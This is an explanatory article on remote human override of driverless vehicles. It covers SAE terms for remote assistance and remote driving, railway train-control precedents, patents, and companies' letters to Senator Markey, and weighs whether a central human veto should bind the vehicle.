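# Remote human override of driverless vehicles as a model for central control of autonomous systems

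## How a remote human can overrule a driverless vehicle

A driverless vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle driven entirely by hardware and software, which engineers call the automated driving system (ADS). The companies that run these vehicles employ people at remote centres who can look through a vehicle's cameras and help when the ADS cannot handle a situation. With a remote override, the vehicle would also flag actions that its own software rates as possibly dangerous, and a person at the centre could countermand them.

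Barbara Wendling chaired the committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary at SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), she gives the example of a double-parked vehicle blocking a driverless vehicle's lane. The driverless vehicle can get past only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic, so it stops, alerts a person in the fleet operations centre and waits for an answer. That person can drive it past the obstacle with a joystick over a wireless link, or send instructions and let the automated driving system (ADS) make the pass.

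### The request loop

The exchange begins inside the vehicle, where the ADS's planner keeps generating possible manoeuvres, in this case crossing the line to pass. In an override design, a further routine estimates the manoeuvre's risk, *r*, which might be the probability of a collision, and compares it with a threshold *θ*. If *r* is below *θ*, the vehicle goes ahead; if *r* is above *θ*, it holds back and flags the manoeuvre for a human. A low threshold produces false alarms, which are flags on safe manoeuvres, while a high one produces misses, which are dangerous manoeuvres that no human sees.

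Services on the road today start their requests a little differently. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, uses "triggers" for circumstances that exceed what the automated driving system (ADS) can handle by design. The vehicle therefore requests help because it has found no acceptable way forward, rather than because it has found one and rates it as dangerous. These conditions are nearly equivalent behind a double-parked van, but they differ when the planner has a bad plan and a low estimate of its risk.

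The vehicle sends the flag to the centre with pictures and a question. At the robotaxi company Waymo, the person who receives it sees live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the sensors have detected, and can rewind the video, according to *Fleet response* (2024). The question tends to be narrow. In Waymo's example, a vehicle at a construction site with oddly arranged cones requests confirmation of which lane the cones close.

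A dispatcher at the centre, either a person or routing software, assigns the request to a free operator, who looks at the scene and answers. The answer may be very short. Kartik Tiwari, co-founder of the trucking start-up Starsky Robotics, explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Teleoperations Will Keep Humans in the AV Loop* that the company's operator would look at the scene and press a button, and the truck would change lanes. Waymo's staff can also mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a whole path.

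The vehicle then carries out the operator's answer. The ADS still has to fit the manoeuvre between other road users, because the operator's picture is a fraction of a second old. The scene may also have changed considerably while the request was open. Waymo's software keeps processing sensor data while it waits, and sometimes the problem disappears before anyone answers, for example when the van drives off.

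Sometimes no operator answers the vehicle, because they are all busy or the mobile network has dropped out. The designer has to decide in advance whether the vehicle will then keep waiting, carry out its plan, or bring itself to a safe stop. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, several of them choose the safe stop, typically at the side of the road.

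An incident in Austin, Texas, involved most of these steps. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has not yet determined a cause.

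### Supervisory control, from the seabed to the street

Engineers worked out this division of labour for undersea machines decades before the first commercial rides in driverless cars. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of submersibles and of their mechanical arms and sensors, with particular attention to human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems.

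The supervisor in such a system gives instructions to a computer rather than operating the machine by hand. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes at length Sheridan's 1989 description of this arrangement. The human intermittently sends the computer goals, constraints, plans and orders for a limited task. The computer reports progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. Between instructions, the machine carries out the task using its own sensing. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, put this into practice with a computer-controlled manipulator system called SUPERMAN. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task, and the machine did the well-defined subtasks.

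By 1983, the idea had spread well beyond the seabed. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) listed such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and the monitoring of hospital patients. Traffic adds a difficulty because a vehicle in a live lane, unlike the mechanical arm, often cannot hold still while its supervisor thinks.

By 2019, Nissan had designed a way to apply supervisory control to city streets, based on software that NASA staff use to visualise and supervise robots. Nissan's *Seamless Autonomous Mobility* gives the example of a crash scene where police use hand signals to direct cars across double yellow lines and against the lights. The car's sensors can locate obstacles, read the traffic light and perhaps recognise some gestures, but in Nissan's view, working out what other road users are doing takes human judgment.

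So the car stops safely and calls the command centre. The request goes to the first available "mobility manager", who studies the camera images and sensor data and then "paints" a virtual lane around the obstruction. The manager waits for the police officer's wave before releasing the car. The car drives itself along the lane and returns to normal operation once it is clear. The system also stores the location and the solution and sends them to the rest of the fleet, so other cars can avoid the spot or get through with less help.

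Nissan claimed that one trained manager could safely supervise at least ten vehicles, though it gave no test data for the figure. By painting a lane, the manager in this example permits the car to ignore a traffic light, which its own rules would forbid, whereas a veto would block something the car was going to do.

### What the standard terms cover

Companies, researchers and legislators used various names for these arrangements (fleet response, teleassist, remote guidance, teleoperation) until standards bodies standardised the terms. The reference document is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. It is based on the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. This includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, recognising and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres,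 and signalling with lights or horn. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of the task.

A second concept is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may reach it by pulling onto the shoulder, but stopping in the current lane can also count, so a vehicle in a minimal risk condition may still block traffic.

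With these two notions in hand, the human roles are easier to tell apart:

- In remote driving, a distant human performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. J3016 gives this person authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed.
- In remote assistance, a distant human provides information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS goes on performing the entire driving task.
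- In remote monitoring, a distant human watches and has no channel through which to intervene. J3016 defines "monitor" but not this compound. The definition comes from Bogdoll and colleagues, who make it level 0 of their own scale.

The remote person's role affects how engineers classify the vehicle. If the person in Wendling's example takes the joystick, the vehicle counts as Level 3, which relies on a human to take over. If the person sends instructions instead, it counts as Level 4, which must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

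The line between remote assistance and driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. In one J3016 example, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. But recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and the ADS is supposed to do all of that task during remote assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that, under the standard, an assistant may classify the bag but may not pass the classification to the ADS. They therefore call the definition insufficient and put such help on a separate level. The Austin prompt asked for this kind of classification, but the NTSB still applies the J3016 term "remote assistance" to the exchange.

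Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues more bluntly in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. He has a point about their influence, since a one-word answer sent the Austin car past the bus. But J3016 still marks a real difference in who steers, because an ADS that does its own steering can brake for a child the remote human never saw.

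A veto is hard to classify because the vehicle must obey it, unlike advice, but the person who issues it neither steers nor brakes. J3016 comes closest at Level 4, where the ADS takes the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if a user requests one. The vocabulary from the UK's standards body, BSI (2023), is stricter. It excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, and classes such interventions as remote driving when they are made from beyond line of sight. On that reading, an operator who vetoes a manoeuvre at the last moment is a remote driver.

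International rule-makers have not agreed on the terms either. A proposal in a United Nations working group would treat "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as the same thing and describe the subject as a developing area, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

### Four design choices

Either the vehicle or a remote supervisor can start the exchange between them. If the vehicle starts it, one operator can serve many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, and none of them watches a vehicle continuously. But an override that depends on the vehicle's request fails when the vehicle needs help and doesn't call. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman locates the safety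 problem in a vehicle that should have called and "is driving confused without realizing it". A supervisor who is allowed to start the exchange can catch some of these cases, but only by watching the vehicles, which takes far more people.

The remote human's answer can be a binding override, which the ADS must obey, or advice, which the ADS can compare with its own sensor data and discard. Voyage, a start-up in the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, used a hybrid in which a remote human drove the car but an automatic function could stop it or cap its speed to prevent a collision.

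A vehicle's default when the remote human doesn't respond matters most while the vehicle is moving. A car already stopped behind a van can wait with little harm, but a car in the middle of a lane change has no neutral option, because waiting means continuing whatever it is doing. If the default is to proceed, the human can respond only within the time the vehicle allows, and a network failure has the same effect as consent.

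The operator's powers can be narrow or wide. A veto only forbids an action, while a command tells the vehicle what to do, such as take a particular lane, follow a path or proceed. Argo AI, another company in the survey, allowed its operators only to authorise actions that the ADS had recommended. This power is nearly the same as a veto if the vehicle waits for a response, because the operator can forbid the action by doing nothing.

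The choices interact. In a hypothetical variant of the blocked-lane example, the planner proposes to pass the double-parked van, and the oncoming lane is clear. The operator rewinds the video, notices that a courier walked in front of the van and has not come out again, and answers "no".

| Who starts | Does the answer bind? | On silence | The human may | How the incident ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
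| Vehicle | No | Wait | Advise | The ADS compares the "no" with its own data, detects nobody, and may pass anyway. |
| Vehicle | Yes | Wait | Only forbid | The vehicle stays put until the van leaves or the operator lifts the veto. |
| Vehicle | Yes | Proceed | Only forbid | The vehicle stays if the "no" arrives in time. If every operator is busy, it passes, and the courier may step out in front of it. |
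| Vehicle | Yes | Stop safely | Forbid or command | The operator sends the vehicle round by another street. If nobody answers, it pulls over. |
| Supervisor | Yes | Proceed | Only forbid | The operator can stop the vehicle even if it raised no flag, but only if the operator happens to be watching. |

If the operator is wrong and the courier left long ago, the veto only delays the vehicle by a few minutes, unless it is standing somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing. A mistaken command is worse, because an operator who overlooks an oncoming car and orders the vehicle out causes the danger, and a vehicle that must obey cannot avoid it. A designer could therefore reasonably make vetoes binding and let the vehicle reject commands.

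### How present services differ from a binding override

Remote staff in today's American driverless services mostly advise the vehicles. All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, cited an industry practice under which the automated driving system (ADS) alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Waymo says its ADS can "use or reject" its agents' advice.

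Remote staff today mainly get a hesitant vehicle moving again. An override would instead require them to hold back a vehicle that is ready to go, and few of the published descriptions cover that situation.

Some parts of an override exist. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Senate office. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped Waymo vehicle. California's rules, as summarised by Bogdoll and colleagues, let a remote operator order the ADS into a minimal risk condition. Germany's 2021 legislation comes closest to the full design. It lets a "technical supervisor" deactivate the vehicle, authorise manoeuvres that the ADS proposes, or offer alternatives. But the supervisor rules on a manoeuvre only when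 the vehicle cannot continue on its own, so a dangerous manoeuvre that the planner has chosen and the vehicle can carry out would not be referred to the supervisor.

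## The case for a binding central veto

A binding central veto would give a remote human more power than Germany's technical supervisor has, because the human could forbid a manoeuvre that the vehicle was ready to carry out. The politicians, lawyers and engineers whose concerns could support such a veto mostly want smaller measures, such as licensed staff or better emergency plans. The strongest case for a veto therefore relies on arguments they made for other purposes.

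### What people can read in a scene

One argument rests on the social and legal knowledge that people bring to a street:

1. Whether a manoeuvre is safe or lawful can depend on what other people intend, or on who has the authority to direct traffic.
2. A person watching the video can often tell, where the ADS cannot.
3. An ADS that may reject the person's answer will weigh it against its own mistaken reading of the scene.
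4. Therefore the person's "no" should bind the ADS.

Nissan's example of a crash scene, where police wave cars through against the lights, shows why a vehicle might need human help. That need justifies only advice, and the case for a veto depends on what happens when the operator and the vehicle disagree. If an operator remembers that a courier walked in front of a parked van, but the automated driving system (ADS) detects nobody, the system has no basis for acting on her warning.

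The argument's weak spot is the claim that people read scenes better than driving software does. Each new generation of software could make that false, and it isn't always true now, as the agent in Michigan showed by answering "No" about a loading school bus.

### A second judge

A veto could help even if people were no better than the ADS at reading streets, provided that they made different mistakes.

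1. An error in what the ADS perceives carries over into its estimate of risk. If it has not detected a cyclist, it will rate a turn across her path as safe.
2. A separate judge will sometimes notice the cyclist.
3. Therefore the separate judge should have the power to stop the turn, so that the vehicle makes it only when both judges fail.

Suppose the ADS plans a dangerous manoeuvre with probability *p*, and a human who reviews it fails to block it with probability *q*. The vehicle then carries it out with probability *p* × *q*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 in 10 (invented figures), human review reduces the chance of a dangerous manoeuvre to 1 in 100,000.

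But *q* has to be the human's error rate on the scenes the ADS got wrong, and those are probably harder than average. The human also looks through the vehicle's own cameras, so mud on a lens can mislead both the human and the ADS. Railway engineers call this a common-mode fault, which the EU railway agency's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines as a fault common to items that are meant to be independent. If the human misses half the dangerous plans in such scenes, the veto only halves the danger there.

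### A view of many vehicles

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars stopped in junctions and live lanes, and some blocked others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, notes that clearing such a jam could mean freeing the cars in a particular order, which may be difficult if the company treats each vehicle as independent.

He also speculated about what he calls the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order. Perhaps Waymo's staff could still reach the cars but had nothing to recommend that the cars would accept. Waymo's own explanation was a backlog of requests. Smith does not call for a veto, but his observation supplies the main premise of an argument for binding instructions:

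1. Some jams and dangers arise from the way several vehicles stand or move together.
2. A centre receives data from all of its vehicles, while each vehicle senses only its own surroundings.
3. Clearing a jam takes a sequence in which some vehicles wait while others move, and one vehicle that rejects its instruction can spoil the sequence.
4. Therefore the centre's instructions should bind.

This conclusion extends beyond a veto, which can keep more cars from joining the jam but cannot move the car that is blocking the exit. Moving that car requires a command, which is the riskier power. A company's control centre also has data only from its own fleet, so it cannot coordinate the human drivers or a rival's robotaxis in the same junction.

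### A person who can answer for the decision

In a letter to Waymo on 3 February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) described remote staff as a "critical backup" for moments when a vehicle cannot work out the correct driving decision. The letter complains that many of them need no driving licence and that no federal or state law explicitly requires them to be sober on duty. If an intoxicated operator were involved in a crash, it adds, the question of liability would be unresolved. An argument for a veto follows if one accepts three premises:

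1. When a driving decision injures somebody, someone should be able to explain it and bear the consequences.
2. Regulators can license, test and discipline a person in ways that they cannot apply to software.
3. A person can fairly answer only for decisions that she had the power to change.
4. Therefore a named person should have binding authority over dangerous manoeuvres.

One objection is that the company can be held accountable instead of a named operator, since courts can fine it and regulators can take away its permit. Naming an operator might even make accountability worse. If she has three seconds to use her authority, she becomes a convenient person to blame for a design she didn't choose.

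Senator Markey's office asked for information and for centres in the United States, but not for a veto. It compares operators to aircraft dispatchers, who are regulated and decide on routes and altitudes jointly with the captain. Either the dispatcher or the captain can therefore block a plan, but they normally have far longer to discuss a route than an operator has to stop a car.

### Trains that move only with permission

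Railways come closest to putting central authority into practice. In the radio-based version of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train needs a "movement authority", or permission to run to a specific location.

The interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting settings of signals and points, sends data about occupied track and prepared routes to a central computer called the radio block centre. This computer calculates an authority for each train in its territory and transmits it by radio to the train's on-board computer, according to Railway News' *What is an RBC (Radio Block Centre)?* (2025).

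The on-board computer then works out how fast the train may go and still stop in time. Ignoring reaction time and gradient, the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the end of the authority is √(2*ad*), where *a* is the train's deceleration. A train that can slow by 0.7 metres per second every second may travel at about 135 km/h with a kilometre left, but only about 67 km/h with 250 metres left.

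If a train driver approaches a stop signal too fast, the computer warns him and then brakes. ERA's *ERTMS/ETCS Functional Requirements Specification* (2007) requires the warning to come at least five seconds before the braking. If the train passes the signal anyway, the emergency brake comes on and stays on until the train stops.

The American counterpart is positive train control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Positive Train Control systems* (2020) requires these systems to "reliably and functionally prevent" certain accidents. The Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC System Information* lists four: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excess speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running over a main-line switch in the wrong position. If the driver fails to act, the system can stop the train before it reaches a stop signal.

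Under both arrangements, refusal is the default, so a train may not go further if the dispatcher forgets to send a permission or the radio fails to deliver it. The centre can also put a timer on part of an ETCS authority, and the train loses that part when the timer runs out. If the radio link fails, ERA lets each country choose whether the train applies the emergency brake, applies full ordinary braking, or continues to the end of the authority it already holds. Continuing is tolerable because the system has already reserved the track up to that point.

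A veto on a flagged manoeuvre resembles this only if the vehicle waits for an answer.

Another reason for caution about the railway precedent is that, in ordinary running, the radio block centre and the on-board computer are both machines, and the person they overrule is the driver. Railways are therefore good evidence for central authority but weaker evidence for central *human* authority.

### What a street lacks

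Default refusal depends on several features of a railway, including the fixed track. A train cannot swerve, so the centre can grant permission as a route and a distance, with speed limits along the way. A car constantly adjusts its lane position, speed and gap to the car ahead, so it would need new permission several times a second.

Railways also divide the line into blocks, each of which normally holds no more than one train. The interlocking keeps conflicting trains out, so the centre can clear a train to proceed knowing that no other train is in its way. On a street, cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers enter the space ahead without anyone's permission, so no centre can reserve it. Even on a railway, the protection is mostly against other trains. The four accidents on the American list do not include hitting a person who has stepped onto the track.

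Stopping is safer for a train than for a car. Signals protect a stationary train from the one behind, so railway engineers can build equipment that stops trains when it fails. A car stopped in a live lane depends on the driver behind paying attention.

A train also needs its control centre more than a car does. At 160 km/h, the train in the example above would take about 1.4 kilometres to stop, which is often further than its driver can see. A car at 50 km/h on a dry road can stop roughly 15 metres after its brakes take effect. It can usually deal with a visible hazard by itself, and would often have to do so before the centre could respond.

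ETCS can authorise a train to enter track that another train might occupy, in which case the train runs in "on sight" mode. ERA defines this as driving slowly enough to stop short of obstacles, and makes the driver partly responsible for safety. So when the centre cannot guarantee a clear path, the railway relies on the driver's judgment. A centre can never guarantee a clear path on a city street, which counts against moving the decision there from the vehicle.

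### Proposals for outside control

Inventors and researchers have nonetheless tried to design a central authority for roads. Ferren (2018), in *Systems and Methods for Centralized Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application, proposes that a vehicle should hand control to an "offboard panel of experts" when it can no longer be certain enough of driving safely. What it does first depends on the urgency:

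- If the problem can wait, the vehicle hands over at once.
- If the problem is urgent, the vehicle first puts itself in a "passively safe state", for example by parking out of the traffic or slowing down on a straight, clear road.
- If it cannot reach such a state quickly and safely, it hands control to the driver.

The panel may advise a supervisor who has the final say, or it may vote within a time limit, giving more weight to members with relevant expertise. A vote might improve the judgment, but it would make it less clear who is responsible, and clear responsibility was one of the reasons for having a human decide.

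In Ferren's main example, a car comes to water across a residential street and pulls into an empty parking lane. The panel watches other vehicles drive through, concludes that the water is a shallow puddle and tells the car to proceed. If only a four-wheel-drive truck had got through, the panel could hold back a smaller car. This is a good case for human judgment, but only because the car has already stopped by itself, which was the urgent decision. The design also relies on a driver in the car as a fallback, and a driverless vehicle has no driver.

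The application has a second part that looks more like railway practice. A regulator could send rules to every vehicle entering a defined area, which the vehicles would have to obey until they left. They would also hold fallback rules in case they lost contact with the regulator. Because the rules arrive before the vehicle needs them, nobody has to approve or forbid a manoeuvre while it is under way. Ferren also imagines "harbor masters" who remotely park the cars in a garage. Garage operators can control who enters and keep speeds low, so a garage meets more of the railway's conditions than an open street does.

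The company Applied Minds filed Ferren's application, and Ferren (2024) is a later patent with the same title. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new, non-obvious and properly described. They do not test whether it prevents crashes, so the patent documents an idea but does not show that it works.

A University of Michigan project had a similar aim. *'Air traffic control' for driverless cars could speed up deployment* (Moore, 2019) reports that the researchers wanted to use "instantaneous crowdsourcing" to give on-board systems a human backup in real time, with nobody in the driver's seat. Ferren also compares his scheme to air traffic control. The comparison supports a binding veto less than it seems to, because a pilot may depart from a controller's instructions in an emergency.

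### When the veto causes the harm

Stopping a vehicle is sometimes more dangerous than letting it continue. A car that has started to cross a railway line, for example, is usually safer if it finishes crossing than if it stops on the tracks.

A fixed risk threshold is a sensible rule for when a vehicle should flag a manoeuvre to a human operator, but to decide whether to veto the manoeuvre, the operator has to compare the risk of continuing with the risk of stopping. Suppose that completing a turn carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, while stopping halfway carries a 1 in 200 chance. A vehicle with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would flag the turn, and an operator who vetoed it out of caution would make a collision five times as likely.

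Even railways face dangers that their control systems cannot handle automatically. *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), an interim working paper from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, describes how a signaller can respond. The signaller, who directs the trains in a district, marks an emergency area on a screen, and the system reduces the movement authority of every connected train in or near it. The default target speed is zero, but the signaller can choose a low speed instead.

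The engineers chose not to trigger the emergency brake on every train. They thought doing so would add little safety, wear out brakes, possibly damage heavy freight trains, and take away the driver's chance to avoid stopping in an unsuitable place. They have not yet decided how to handle "non-stopping areas", but one option is to require a speed above zero there. The safety reviewers questioned whether a signaller facing imminent danger would have time to draw an area, and suggested preparing some in advance.

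Under ERA's rules, an ETCS on-board computer can also reject a shorter authority proposed by the radio block centre. It checks whether the train can stop at the new point and, if not, keeps the old authority. The train must still brake if it receives an immediate emergency stop order.

A road version could follow the same pattern. The vehicle would always have to obey a veto on *starting* a manoeuvre, since a car that is waiting safely can usually keep waiting. It would have to obey a veto on a manoeuvre already under way only if it had somewhere safe to stop. These rules would protect the courier in front of the van without stranding a car on a level crossing.

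The problem of what counts as a safe stop remains. Smith has pressed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition. He says a vehicle that would pause in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not arguably belongs in Level 3, the class that relies on a human to take over.

### A veto that depends on the vehicle's own flag

The argument for a second judge depends on the human seeing the dangerous plan. In the basic design, she sees it only if the vehicle flags it, and the software that made the plan also estimates its risk. If the ADS has missed the cyclist, it will probably send no flag, so the human won't be able to apply her better judgment.

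A veto triggered by a flag can stop only the dangerous plans that the vehicle flags. In a hypothetical case where a vehicle flags 40% of its dangerous plans and the operator correctly vetoes 95% of those, the veto stops 38% of all the dangerous plans. A perfect operator would raise that figure to only 40%. If the vehicle instead flagged 80% of its dangerous plans, the original operator would stop 76%.

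One remedy is to draw flags from several sources. Ferren lists failed sensors, disagreement between the laser scanner and the infrared camera, a road that doesn't match the map, and low confidence in a detected pedestrian's position. A vehicle could also raise a flag when an evasive manoeuvre has not had the expected effect. Comparing separate sensors is more useful than relying on a single risk score because one sensor may be right when another is wrong, but it does not help when all the sensors are wrong in the same way.

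*Arguing Machines* (2017) takes the idea further by adding a second AI system and calling in a human when the two disagree by more than a set threshold. The researchers applied it to image classification and then to semi-autonomous driving. Lowering the threshold reduces errors but gives people more to review. The two systems use different software, but similar training data could still give both the same blind spot.

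The centre could instead detect the danger itself. *Artificial Intelligence Methods and Systems for Remote Monitoring and Control* (2023), another patent application, describes a centre that combines sensor data from many vehicles, including some it does not control. One car's camera could reveal a pedestrian hidden from another car. The centre compares each vehicle's risk with a safe level, takes control if the margin is too small, and returns control once the vehicle is safe again.

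In principle, this removes the dependence on the vehicle's own flag. But in the application, software monitors the fleet. The centre's screen shows green, yellow or red, and the decision to take control no longer requires a human.

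## The case for leaving the last word to the vehicle

At most American operators of driverless vehicles, remote staff only advise, and the vehicle can reject their suggestions. Seven companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Markey between 17 February and 26 March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's remote specialists can offer a truck information and suggestions, and that the truck acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, called the on-board system the "primary, real-time authority for safe operation" in his company's letter.

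### Why the companies let the vehicle refuse

The companies give the vehicle the last word mainly because it has more recent data than the operator. Waymo put the average exchange, from request to answer, at "a matter of seconds". A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second would travel 15 metres during a three-second exchange.

Waymo pointed the senator to a video of this. A remote agent proposes a path, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. Motional, a robotaxi developer, described the same check. Its ADS checks its surroundings again when it is about to carry out a plan, and if it detects an object in the planned path, it stays put regardless of what the agent suggested.

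This argument is good when the human and the ADS disagree about where things are, but weaker when they disagree about what something means. For example, if a police officer has held up a hand for a minute, a three-second-old picture shows the gesture as well as a new one.

The companies also argue that the vehicle has to be safe without a mobile connection, because connections fail. Aurora formally requires that a truck's safety should not suffer if a specialist doesn't respond, for whatever reason. In that case, the truck might pull off the freeway by itself. Waymo added that the ADS handles collision avoidance alone and that its requests to remote staff are not meant to help with it.

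A vehicle that can manage without an answer may still be endangered by a bad one. If no answer comes, the vehicle stays stopped or looks for somewhere to stop, but a wrong "go" may send it into a junction. An unreliable link also does not rule out a binding veto, since a vehicle could obey every veto that arrives and make a safe stop when nothing arrives.

The remaining reason is security, for which Aurora and Waymo gave different arguments. Aurora's trucks have no channel for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder has no such controls to take over. Waymo wrote that its ADS is in control and can reject any guidance it rates as unsafe. An intruder who gained access to a veto channel could not steer a vehicle either, but might be able to stop a great many of them.

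All of these reasons apply to instructions to *move*. In every refusal the companies described, the car refuses to go somewhere, either because it is waiting for the cyclist or because there is an object in the path. None of them gave an example in which a remote human tells a waiting vehicle to stay where it is and the vehicle rightly sets off anyway. The letters therefore make a strong case against binding commands to move, but hardly any case against a binding veto on starting a manoeuvre.

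### How the seven designs differ

The companies use similar language, but they give their remote staff different powers.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the ADS does with their input | If the answer or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Acts on it only if it finds a safe way | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Approve choices that the vehicle proposes, or suggest one | Validates it first, and may reject, adjust or delay it | Blocks expired commands; the company described no fallback manoeuvre |
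| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Checks the surroundings again before moving | Moves to a safe position, or keeps one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Overrides input that could create a safety risk | Comes to a safe state |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path, on request | Determines whether and how to follow it | Can pull over without help |
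| Waymo | Advise on request; specialists also have a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | Uses or rejects advice | Drives on to a suitable place and pulls over |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, or drive it as a last resort | Grants direct control only at 2 mph or less, then caps it at 10 mph | Checks the connection before accepting direct control; the company described no fallback manoeuvre |

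May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and ride services, told the senator that its agents are "incapable of overriding the vehicle". Its design may still give them something close to a veto, as Argo AI's did, because they approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. If the vehicle needs that approval, it makes such a move only when the agent has agreed and the vehicle's own check has passed. Motional's agents have a similar power when a stopped vehicle sends them a plan. In both cases the power covers only the manoeuvres that the vehicle submits.

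Waymo's ADS, by contrast, may request context "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The car is therefore not necessarily waiting while an agent studies the picture.

Waymo also has a tool that does not fit well with the rest of its letter. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. When Waymo wrote to the senator, it had never used the tool outside training. The tool is meant for cases where the vehicle's own safe stop has left it in danger, and such cases are a reason to give someone outside the vehicle a little authority.

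Tesla gives its staff much more control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination and restart its systems. If everything else fails, they can drive it. Tesla justified this as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or a field technician. The automated driving system still has to grant access. The software also checks the connection and the vehicle's health, and accepts direct control only from a standstill.

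The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey said all seven companies had promised to ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter refers to a "carefully validated safety envelope" around remote actions but does not contain that promise, which may have come in the correspondence that followed.

Crash reports since March give some idea of what the envelope does. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek of reports to the federal road safety regulator, lists these cases:

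- In Austin in July 2025, a remote operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In Austin in January 2026, a car under remote control hit a construction barrier at 9 mph.
- In Houston in May, a car hit a tree stump.
- In Dallas in August, a car hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer.
- In Austin in August, a car hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

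The August crashes damaged only property, and the speed cap presumably helped keep the others minor. But the on-board software did not stop the cars from hitting stationary objects while a human had control. Tesla has not published how often its operators take over, and they do so when a car is stuck in a tight spot. Five crashes therefore cannot show whether remote driving is riskier than the alternatives. The crashes do support the other companies' reluctance to let a remote human's command go straight to the wheels.

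### A best practice and an audit

The companies share a reference document, the best practice that AVSC published in November 2023. Aurora told the senator that it had led the effort to create the document's definitions, so the best practice is the industry's own account of how remote assistance should work.

AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, described one of its examples to AutoVision News. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder. The ADS detects the lines but requests confirmation before following them, because the road rules usually forbid driving there. The remote assistant checks the camera images and confirms, and the vehicle follows the lines around the works.

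AVSC treats this exchange as not safety-critical, so the assistant has no duty to notice a danger and intervene. Koopman called the document useful and timely, and read it as leaving the vehicle fully responsible for safe operation. The label formally settles who is responsible, but a wrong answer can still put people in danger. If the temporary lines were left over from the day before and the shoulder is now full of workers, an assistant who confirms the route sends the vehicle towards them, and their safety depends on whether the ADS detects them in time.

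In 2025 Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its remote assistance against the best practice. The auditors reviewed training and working methods and spent several days watching operations on site. Waymo (2025) announced that its policies and practices followed the best practice and said it was the first autonomous driving company to complete such an audit. It added in its letter to the senator that the auditors had examined cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving.

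The audit is useful evidence that Waymo does what it claims, but it does not measure how well the arrangement works. An auditor can confirm that agents have had the prescribed training, and that they advise rather than steer, without finding out how often the ADS rejects a bad answer. Waymo announced the result in November 2025, and two months later one of its cars passed the school bus in Austin because an agent gave it a wrong answer.

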